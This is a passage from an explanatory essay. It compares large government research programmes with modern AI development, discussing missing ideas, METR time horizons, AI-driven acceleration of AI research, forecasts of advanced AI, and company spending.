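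Cancer research funding also helped against AIDS, which was unknown in 1971. The government had paid for a large search for viruses that cause human cancers. The search found few, but it trained many people to study retroviruses, and that experience helped scientists identify HIV, a retrovirus, in 1983 and 1984. AZT, the first drug approved against HIV, was a failed cancer drug from 1964.

The two computing programmes had a similar problem. Japan's trade ministry planned machines that would run logical rules on many processors at once, and expected them to lead to computers that understood speech and translated languages. Its engineers built the parallel machines and reached the lower end of their speed target. But ordinary processors improved so quickly that few customers wanted special hardware, and logical rules worked poorly for everyday language. Translation and speech recognition later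 improved mainly through programs that learned from large amounts of data.

Fear of the Japanese project helped DARPA get money for its Strategic Computing programme. DARPA estimated in its 1983 plan that a driverless vehicle's vision would need at least 10 billion instructions a second, hundreds of times the speed of the fast computers of the day. In 1987 the vehicle followed roads at up to about 20 kilometres an hour, but shadows and changes in light interfered with its vision. The Army had wanted a vehicle that could cross open country, and the project ended soon afterwards.

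Both programmes left behind trained people and tools. The Japanese ministry gave away its software, and hundreds of engineers had learned about parallel computing. DARPA's money supported early speech recognition and a research van at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1989 a small neural network learned to steer that van from examples of a person driving. Researchers from the same university went on to help build the driverless cars of the 2000s. DARPA had funded part of the solution as a minor project more than thirty years before driverless taxis opened to the public.

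### Whether more money would have helped

None of the five was as large as the Manhattan Project. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of American GDP, while the American programmes among the five probably never took more than about 0.05%. Supporters of concentrated programmes can argue that governments funded only a modest effort after announcing a great one.

Fusion is the best evidence for this objection. In 1976 American planners compared several budgets for reaching a demonstration power station. They thought the largest budget could produce one by about 1990 and the smallest never would. Actual spending on magnetic fusion later fell below the smallest budget. The planners wanted the money, so their dates were probably optimistic, but the government never tried the larger programme, so it can't be counted as a failure.

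By the waiting-time formula, ten times the effort would cut the wait by about two thirds if a is 0.5, but only by a fifth if a is 0.1. More money would probably have bought fusion researchers larger machines sooner, but its benefit to cancer research in 1971 or computer vision in 1983 is less clear. If DARPA had paid for a very expensive computer that could run 10 billion instructions a second, it would still have had no good program to run on it.

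### Known science, unfinished engineering

A popular rule is that concentrated programmes succeed when the science is known and only engineering remains. It does quite well on the famous cases:

| Programme | What people knew when it began | What the rule predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942 | Fission, and roughly how a bomb would work | Success, with some doubt | Success |
| Apollo, 1961 | The physics, and how to build smaller rockets and capsules | Success | Success |
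| Nuclear aircraft, 1946 | How reactors and jet engines worked | Success | Failure |
| Fusion, 1951 | The reaction, but not how plasma would behave | Unclear | Unfinished |
| War on Cancer, 1971 | Some treatments, but not the cause | Failure | Failure, with large partial gains |
| Fifth Generation, 1982 | How to build logic machines, but not how to make them understand language | Machines but no understanding | As predicted |
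| Strategic Computing, 1983 | Not how a computer could see reliably | Failure | Mostly failure |

The nuclear aircraft is the clearest mistake. Its physics was well understood, but made the engineering very hard. Groves could tolerate a tenfold error in the size of a bomb's core because he could build larger factories, but no amount of money lets an aircraft designer make up for a twofold error in weight.

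The speed of trials also affects how large a gap a programme can cross. Apollo's engineers cured the F-1 engine's instability by repeated testing, without a full theory of it. Fusion researchers also lacked a full theory of unstable plasma, but their machines take far longer to build. ITER grew out of a summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, and its managers now plan to start using the full fusion fuel in 2039. Fusion researchers can run many experiments on one machine, but a flaw in its basic size or shape may take a generation to correct.

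So forecasters would do better to also ask whether extra money can make up for a wrong estimate, and how long the next attempt takes after a failure. With these questions, they would have distinguished the submarine from the aircraft in 1946 and had reason to doubt fusion in 1951. But we chose the questions knowing the results, and seven cases are too few to test them properly.

### What people said at the time

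Some contemporaries did identify the missing results. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, compared an all-out effort to cure cancer with trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws. In 1984 the AI researcher Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the autonomous vehicles failed to roll and the Fifth Generation project made no progress. Both men were experts in their fields but did not lead the programmes, so they knew the problems and had less reason to hide them.

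Other experts were badly wrong. In 1948 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought a nuclear aircraft would take about 15 years and more than $1 billion. The government spent roughly that much time and money without producing one. The physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. Vannevar Bush was too pessimistic. In December 1945 he told the US Senate that an accurate 3,000-mile missile would be impossible for many years, but the R-7 flew less than 12 years later.

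Outsiders might have done slightly better by ignoring dates and asking exactly what was missing. Spiegelman could name a whole area of missing knowledge, while Bush doubted that engineers could improve rockets and guidance that already worked in a cruder form. But people repeat these warnings because they turned out to be memorably right or wrong, while thousands of ordinary predictions from the same years are forgotten. We can't tell from a few quotations how often experts could sort good programmes from bad ones.

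### Which programmes enter the record

Programmes seem better at crossing large gaps than they are, because people remember successes more readily than failures and governments prefer goals that already look close. Suppose 20 of 100 possible goals are near and 80 are far, and a large programme would reach 80% of the near ones and 10% of the far ones. A government that chose goals at random would then succeed 24% of the time.

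Now suppose it funds 18 near goals and only eight far ones. It should succeed about 15 times in 26, or 58% of the time. If historians cover nine in ten of the successes but only three in ten of the failures, 81% of the programmes they cover will be successes. The share of successes rises from 24% to 81%, although the programmes are no more powerful.

Real programmes show the same kind of selection. The United States spent little on the atomic bomb until British scientists had shown that it could be small enough to carry, and von Braun recommended going to the Moon because he thought the United States could get there first. In both cases, experts judged the distance before the government spent large sums. That was sensible policy, but it means the record contains few examples of huge budgets spent on something that looked far away.

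AI Impacts also searched specifically for jumps. It collected around ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty, and its methodology page describes the final set as heavily skewed towards large discontinuities. Grace found a large, robust jump in 32% of the trends, but because of this skew she treats that figure as at most an upper limit on how common such jumps are. Large jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress in the sample, which is probably also higher than their share in technology generally.

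The two AI trends in the study were fairly smooth. Chess programs got at most about four years ahead of their trend, in 2008. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that made image recognition much more accurate, was only a few years ahead of its trend, which was very short. Grace thought two trends were too few to show whether AI differs from other technologies.

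## How many steps AI has left, and how fast they are being taken

AI Impacts' two AI trends, chess and image recognition, both ended before language models became useful. The history since then is short but well recorded, so we can identify the original purpose of each part of today's systems. Counting the missing parts is much harder, and people in the field disagree about whether there are none, one or several.

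### What today's systems were built from

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. It uses a neural network, a web of simple calculations with adjustable strengths called parameters. Developers train the network by showing it examples and adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. Backpropagation, the usual way to calculate those adjustments, became widely known in 1986, but for the next 25 years large networks took too long to train.

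The missing hardware came from video games. A graphics chip calculates the colours of millions of pixels many times a second, so engineers designed it to do many simple sums at once. Training a neural network mostly consists of the same kind of sums. In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, software that let scientists use its graphics chips for other calculations. Five years later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained the image-recognition network AlexNet on two gaming cards in about six days. Given five guesses per picture, it was wrong 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the next-best team's program.

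The next two results came from machine translation. In 2014 the new neural translation programs encoded a whole sentence as one list of numbers before translating it, and they did badly on long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the program refer back to the original words and calculate how much weight to give each one, a method they called attention. In 2017 a team at Google built a translation network, the transformer, that relied on attention and could process all the words of a training sentence together instead of one at a time, which suited graphics chips. The team trained its best version in three and a half days on eight of these chips.

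OpenAI then trained transformers on ordinary text before teaching them any particular task, a stage called pretraining. Its first such model, in 2018, learned from about 7,000 unpublished books. GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and took several hundred thousand times as much computing to train as AlexNet.

Training on human feedback began as safety research. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to give a program a goal that nobody could write as a formula. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better clip in each. After about 900 choices, the robot could do a backflip. OpenAI later used the method to make language models follow instructions, and it became an important part of ChatGPT.

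The latest result on the list is reinforcement learning for reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things and receives a reward when they work. Researchers had developed it largely on games and robots. OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, by rewarding it for solving problems, and it learned to write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

| Result | What people made it for | What heavy spending added |
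|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips | Video games | Chips designed for AI, bought by the hundred thousand |
| Image recognition, 2012 | Labelling photographs | Little at first |
| Attention, 2014, and the transformer, 2017 | Translation | Little at first |
| Human feedback, 2017 | Safety research | Large numbers of paid reviewers |
| Large-scale pretraining, 2018–2020 | Language tasks with few labelled examples | Most of the improvement |
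| Reinforcement learning for reasoning, 2024 | Games and robots, then mathematics and code | Much larger training runs |

### Exploration first, then money

Stanley and Lehman's argument fits the first half of this history well. Someone in 2005 who wanted a machine that could write essays would have had no reason to pay for faster video games or better German translations. The early experiments were also cheap enough for a university or a small team to run.

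After 2018, spending mattered far more. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published measurements showing that prediction errors fell smoothly as they increased a model's size, data and computing power. A company could then estimate how much a model would improve with ten times the spending, much as NASA could calculate how large a Moon rocket had to be. Training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

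Exploration and spending overlap. Google and OpenAI were already rich when their staff worked on the transformer and human feedback, and a rich company can pay for exploration too. Reasoning was more like a planned target, but it was a near one, because models could already write out their working and reinforcement learning already existed.

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks forecast that AI's next big thing would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that somebody had already written the key paper. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, counts this as a success because the transformer paper had appeared in June 2017, but admits that he had no idea the next big thing would be language models and that he was lucky with the date. If someone who had worked in AI for 42 years couldn't tell which published result would matter, the next important stepping stone may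 also be in print already, unnoticed.

### The view that scale and engineering will do the rest

Many researchers at the leading laboratories think no large idea is missing, at least for the capability they care about most, an AI system that can design and build its own successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that handing more of the company's development work to AI would, with enough computing power, lead to such a system. It adds that this is "not inevitable".

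Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028, Cunningham and colleagues report. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

The laboratories know their unreleased models better than anyone else, but they also raise money on the promise of rapid progress. Their main evidence that progress will continue is that it hasn't slowed so far. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considered a future in which progress stalls, perhaps for lack of energy or chips, and thought it unlikely because it saw no flattening yet. That is decent evidence about the next year or two, but weaker beyond that, because progress can look steady until it reaches a step that more computing doesn't help with.

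Their target is also narrower than human-level ability at everything. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, and a program can check many of its results. A system could become very good at AI research and still be unable to run a hospital ward.

### The view that an idea is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has the broader goal of building machines that understand the physical world at least as well as people and animals do. A toddler learns from watching that an unsupported cup will fall, and can use that knowledge to plan. LeCun thinks machines with this kind of understanding must learn to make abstract predictions about the world, without filling in every detail. According to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), he regards language models as "not a viable path" to that goal.

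Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how the brain might inform AI safety, also doubts that language models will become artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means something that can work out unfamiliar problems for itself and act on the answers, as people do when they found companies or start new sciences. But he doesn't conclude that AGI is far away. In 2018 the GPT approach was little more than a paper or two. Seven years later, hundreds of billions of dollars had been spent on it, and its models could pass most written exams. He would start from roughly even odds that another approach could go from obscure papers to AGI within seven years. Critics can cite backpropagation as a slower example, since the mathematics behind it dates from 1970, about four decades before AlexNet.

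Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that existing systems lack the ability to form new concepts. In the discussion below Benson-Tilsen's *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he put the chance of AGI within about 10 to 15 years at 3 to 10%. Asked what would change his mind, he later listed three things:

- an AI that comes up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians
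- an AI that does insightful science on its own
- an AI that matches the language models of the time with 300 times less training data.

The third test is the easiest to put numbers on. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Three hundred times less would be 50 billion tokens, or very roughly 40 billion words. Somebody who hears ten million words a year will have heard 200 million by the age of 20, so even a model that passed this test would need about 200 times as much language as a person does.

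The first two tests are harder to judge. AI systems have helped to prove new theorems, but most proofs use existing concepts. Benson-Tilsen wouldn't be impressed by a program that combined known properties of shapes into thousands of definitions, even if a few turned out to be useful. He wants something closer to the original idea of curvature. He admits that his example of a new concept, angular momentum, was confused, because physicists developed it gradually from many other ideas.

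Raymond Arnold, who took part in the same discussion under the name Raemon, thinks that creativity is mostly combining concepts, and that clever people do it faster and with better building blocks. His view is close to Kauffman's picture of invention, in which new things come from combining old ones. Arnold thinks the models already have the tools but are poor at noticing when their work has gone wrong and at sticking to a long plan. He expects a lot of varied training to fix that. Benson-Tilsen could agree that creativity combines concepts and still ask where the building blocks come from.

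Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, argued that more tinkering is unlikely to help when researchers have had no new parts for a while and have already tried many experiments. In 2023 they had many new parts that nobody had fully explored, and larger models kept supplying more. He therefore expected several years of unusually fast progress, but saw no way to tell whether it would reach AGI.

One missing idea need not mean a long delay. The table above contains about six important results from 2012 to 2024, or one every two years. If AGI needed only one more result of that kind, it might arrive a few years later. But that count includes only ideas that turned out to be useful for the systems people built, so finding a particular missing idea could take much longer.

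### Estimating a date without knowing what is missing

In 2021 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the date of AGI without taking a view on the missing steps. He defined AGI as a set of programs that could do virtually any mental task as well as a person for no more money. He asked what chance of success someone should expect if they had been shut away since 1956, when AI research became a field, and had heard only that nobody had succeeded yet. He called the answer a semi-informative prior.

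The method treats every year as a trial. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/N and n years have failed, then

chance of success within the next m years = m ÷ (N + n + m − 1).

Davidson's central guess for the chance of AGI in the first year of AI research was 1 in 300, based on how often other ambitious research goals had succeeded. By the end of 2020, the field had gone 64 years without achieving it. Given that guess and those 64 years, the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 was 16 ÷ 379, or about 4%. A first-year chance of 1 in 100 would give 9%, and 1 in 1,000 would give 1.5%.

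Years are a poor measure of how much effort has gone into AI, because many more people work on it now than in 1956. Davidson instead counted a trial each time total research effort since 1956 grew by 1%. He assumed AI research effort was growing by about 11% a year, compared with about 4% for research in general, so each year of AI research contained more trials than a year in a typical field. This raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 8%.

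Applying the same method from the start of 2027 shows how much extra effort matters:

| How fast total research effort grows after 2026 | Trials in ten years | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 11% a year | 105 | 5% |
| Doubles every two years | 348 | 15% |
| Doubles every year | 697 | 26% |

These figures use Davidson's 11% for every year up to 2026, although the field has probably grown faster since 2021. The bottom rows are plausible only if the work of AI systems counts as research effort. If it does, even a method that ignores everything AI can do gives a substantial chance within ten years.

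Ignoring what AI can do is also the method's main weakness. Someone who came out of isolation in 2026 and spent an afternoon with a language model would want to revise the estimate, probably upwards. But base rates are a useful check on people who feel certain in either direction.

### Task horizons and hard tests

METR, a research group in Berkeley that tests AI systems, produced the best-known measure of progress. It timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then had AI systems try the same tasks and found the task length, in human working time, at which each system succeeded half the time. METR calls this length the system's 50% time horizon.

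| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that AI's time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered some recent values by up to 20%, and Anthropic later put the doubling time at about four months. At Anthropic's rate, a horizon of 16 hours would grow to 167 hours, a month of full-time work, around the spring of 2027. When METR first published the measure in 2025, it expected systems to reach a month in about 2030.

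METR regards values of this measure above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. To find the point where a system fails half the time, it needs plenty of tasks that the system fails, and it has few long ones. Longer tasks are expensive because they require paying skilled people to spend weeks on each one.

A 16-hour horizon means that a system succeeds at about half of its attempts at tasks that would take a person 16 hours. The system usually finishes much faster than a person would, so the horizon doesn't measure how long it can work alone. A manager can't safely hand over every task of that length, because half of the attempts fail. METR's researchers also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking. The tasks METR uses are self-contained, whereas people who work on something for a month usually have colleagues and a half-written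 plan.

Scores on hard tests have risen just as quickly. FrontierMath's top tier consists of research-level mathematics problems. The best system solved about 5% of them when the tier launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, six months after the best system had scored 0.5%. Astra scored 99.9% with software features that OpenAI had designed, so the software around the model made a large difference.

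Either these tests didn't need a missing idea, or somebody has found it. But the results give little evidence about ideas that the tests don't require. A computer can check the answers to nearly all of these tasks, and developers can train a model on thousands of similar ones. It is therefore hard to tell from the scores alone whether they resemble altitude in rocketry, which rose impressively without bringing amateurs much closer to orbit, or speed, which does bring a rocket closer.

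### How much AI speeds up AI research

The number of missing steps would matter less if AI began to take the steps itself. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its Claude models do, on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It had not reached AL5 in any area.

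Anthropic used internal messages and documents to work out how much of its AI R&D work Claude leads. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's warnings that no standard method exists for measuring this and that using AI to rate AI's work has risks. The share also doesn't measure speed, because a company could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and finish no sooner if other tasks were causing the delay.

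The evidence on how fast AI is advancing changed within weeks. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, that its measures did "not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in development, and that the model was far from able to replace its researchers. On 5 November, after eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

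The two findings are compatible. If AI caused more than half of the extra speed, its contribution alone would raise the pace to between 1.45 and 1.9 times the old rate, which is below Anthropic's threshold of two. METR also included unreleased models, some of which finished training around or after the date of the system card.

METR's estimate depends on an index of benchmark scores, so it misses whatever the benchmarks miss. Outsiders also can't check much of it. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details could help rivals go faster, and promised the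 company's own analysis within weeks. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. It is natural to ask why the company didn't then move 12 times as fast. Part of the answer is that people tend to overestimate such gains, and they had used that model only recently. The rest may lie in work that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes a share f of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed is

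1 ÷ (f/12 + 1 − f).

This equals 1.9 when f is about 52%. So even if the staff were right, the figures would fit a company in which AI speeds up about half of the work and not the rest. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has already found one such delay, which is that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

The acceleration surprised many people who follow AI closely. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from the spring of 2026, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that another experienced forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

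### When progress would feed itself

A single doubling of pace might be the whole effect, or it might begin a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues define this as an acceleration that would continue even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. In that case, better algorithms would make AI more capable, and the more capable AI would find better algorithms.

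Their estimate has three parts. The first is how much research effort it takes to make AI algorithms more efficient. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that each doubling of efficiency takes about twice the effort of the one before. The second is how much efficiency adds to capability. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The third, and least certain, is how much one more point on the index adds to research effort.

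Suppose algorithms become twice as efficient, so the next model gains 4.5 points. If each point makes research 15% more productive, research becomes about 1.9 times as productive overall (1.15 to the power of 4.5). That almost makes up for the next doubling being twice as hard, so the threshold is roughly 15% per point. With a smaller gain per point, progress slows unless people keep adding researchers and chips.

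To see how close the field was, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from AI. They spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, or about 9% per point, compounded. They thought even this was probably too high, but also that the return was rising.

The twelvefold gain in the November figures was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Five points at 15% each would double productivity. If the newer model was fewer than five points ahead of Mythos 5, the staff's estimates would imply a return above the threshold. That wouldn't prove the threshold had been passed, because individual productivity is only one part of research effort and people's estimates of it are unreliable.

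Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill, writing for METR (2026), called the calculation a very loose first draft. They examined many reasons why an acceleration might fade and found none of the evidence overwhelming, so they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Fast progress and self-sustaining progress can also occur separately. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows from the study of epidemics to define a number for AI research, similar to the number of new infections that each infection causes. Growth feeds itself when the number is above one. A field could pass that point before anyone noticed an acceleration, or advance quickly for years below it because companies kept buying chips.

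An acceleration could fade if AI improves only some parts of AI development. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI makes one of them ten times more efficient. The total computing needed falls to 55% of what it was, so training becomes about 1.8 times more efficient. However much AI improves that one process, training can never become more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, with the largest gains where results are easy to check.

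### Agents and open-ended questions

Testing whether AI can do research on a new idea is expensive. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for the model and additional money for computing. It could search the web but couldn't find the answers there. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

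They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing nearly every fault in their computing set-up. This surprised the project's collaborators, most of whom had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and both groups of authors recognised them as similar to their own. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. They began with their most ambitious idea each time, so abandoning ideas too early left them with the weakest. Automated reviewers criticised many of the same flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more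 than half of their model budget unspent.

A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way. Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own way of answering the question. Newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody outside the laboratories knows how much AI progress depends on open-ended questions like these. If most progress comes from improving a known score, agents that fail at open-ended research could still speed it up a great deal.

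### Which steps automation shortens

In the waiting-time formula, AI agents increase effort enormously, but the benefit depends on how much the added effort speeds up each step. Evidence from Anthropic and from Kirgis and colleagues suggests that it speeds up a step a lot when a computer can test the result. For example, an agent can try a thousand ways to make a program run faster and keep the best.

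Agents can design an experiment in minutes, but they still need chips to run it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, but that growth depends on factories and power stations. Some better algorithms help only in very large models, so they may also have to wait for more chips.

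An illustration with invented numbers shows how much the mix matters. Suppose that AI makes testable software work ten times faster, the search for an unknown idea 1.5 times faster and the supply of chips 1.2 times faster. In each row, six years of work remain at the old pace:

| What remains | Time with AI's help |
|---|---|
| Six years of testable software work | 0.6 years |
| Four years of software, two of waiting for chips | 2.1 years |
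| Two years each of software, chips and searching for an idea | 3.2 years |

People who agree about the total distance can therefore disagree by a factor of five about how long it will take. The bottom row also assumes that the idea would have taken two years, which nobody can know in advance.

AI might help more with unknown ideas than this table assumes. Exploration works best when each trial takes few resources, and Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint. But those agents are copies of one or two models and probably miss many of the same things, so they don't amount to 30,000 independent researchers.

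### What the forecasters mean by their dates

Forecasts of advanced AI differ partly because the forecasters have different machines in mind:

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Davidson, 2021 | AI that does virtually any mental task as well as a person, for no more money | 8% chance by 2036 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI company | Middle estimates of about 2028 and 2030, from two forecasters |
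| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Middle estimate of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |

The AI Futures Project is a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its forecast starts from METR's time horizons and is very sensitive to how they grow. Changing how much easier each doubling is than the last can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050. With one forecaster's settings and a steady rate of doubling, the model gave 2035.

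The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel's middle estimate was an 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Combined with a middle date of 2050, this implies about a 40% chance by then. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a middle date of 2047.

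Both forecasts could be right. An AI that writes all of a laboratory's code by 2030 might still be worse than a good lawyer or head teacher in 2045, since nobody can quickly check whether advice to a client or a school was right. But the difference in definitions explains only part of the gap between the forecasts. AI Futures expects automated coders to lead to automated researchers, which would then find whatever is still missing within a few years. Most of the panel seem to expect that feedback to be much weaker, or to be delayed by things outside the laboratory.

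Forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI is progressing. In an August 2025 METR survey, experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's progress on a related measure had nearly doubled in speed. The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded from recent test results that its typical expert substantially underestimates progress. Its panel and AI Futures both made their forecasts before METR's November report. The report should probably shift the panel's forecasts more, because AI Futures had already expected a speed-up of about that size.

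## Who reaches an AI capability first, and how soon others follow

The Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit 33 years before a company did, but in AI, companies are ahead of governments. Companies train the most capable models, and governments use them, test them and argue about how to regulate them. Hobbyists are often less than a year behind, because several companies give away trained models.

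Companies could take the lead because AI, unlike orbital rocketry, gave them something to sell early. A weak language model can still draft an email or finish a line of code, so customers pay for each improvement.

### What companies spend

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta plan to invest about $725 billion in 2026, roughly 77% more than in 2025, according to Silicon Canals. The AI laboratory Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI trends. The table compares these sums with the most expensive years of the two great state programmes.

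| | Spending in one year | In 2026 dollars | Share of American GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | about $0.9 billion | about $17 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1966 | about $3 billion | about $30 billion | just under 0.4% |
| All of NASA, 1966 | $5.9 billion | about $60 billion | 0.7–0.8% |
| Anthropic's computing, at its late-2026 rate | about $40 billion | about $40 billion | 0.1% |
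| Four largest technology investors, 2026 | about $725 billion | about $725 billion | about 2.3% |

After adjusting for consumer prices, the four companies plan to spend about 24 times what Apollo cost in its best-funded year, and more than 40 times the Manhattan Project's peak. As a share of the economy, the difference is only about sixfold. Share of the economy is a better measure of a country's effort, because the American economy has grown so much since 1944. The 2.3% figure somewhat overstates American spending on AI, because the companies also build abroad and Amazon's total includes warehouses.

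Apollo and the Manhattan Project were brief, and AI companies may keep spending for longer. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) reports that analysts expect the largest data-centre owners to spend about 3% of GDP every year from 2027 to 2029. Spending in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000 and then collapsed. AI spending could also fall suddenly if customers want less computing than the companies have built.

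Most of the companies' money also buys capacity to serve those customers. The same chips can train a model and later answer people's questions. An analyst quoted by Advisor Perspectives (2026) thought the four companies were racing for a market in which one supplier of AI computing might win most of the business. The $725 billion is therefore not the price of reaching a new capability.

Anthropic now spends more per year on computing than Apollo did in total at its peak, in constant dollars, up from $433 million in 2023. As a share of GDP, it spends only about a third as much as Apollo did. Anthropic's total includes the computing used to serve customers, so it spends less than this on computing for research.

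### What a government programme could add

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Berg and Ho (2025) estimated in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that such a programme could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027. That would be about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training needed, and 500 times as many as the largest training run known when they wrote.

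They estimated this figure in two ways. First, they supposed that the government would spend the same share of GDP as NASA did at its peak, or $244 billion a year, for three years. If 80% of the money went on hardware and chips gave 30% better value each year, the programme could do about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations in 100 days. Second, they estimated that by the end of 2027 American companies would own AI chips equivalent to 27 million of Nvidia's H100s anyway. Pooling those chips for 100 days would give about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations.

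The chips would need about 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could get this much power, because companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired power stations in 2027. The government could also use emergency powers to give the programme's orders priority, as it did for the Manhattan Project.

They estimate that the programme would bring a training run of this size forward by about two years. Pooling the companies' chips would account for about one of those years, even without much other help, because it would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, which is about a year's normal growth.

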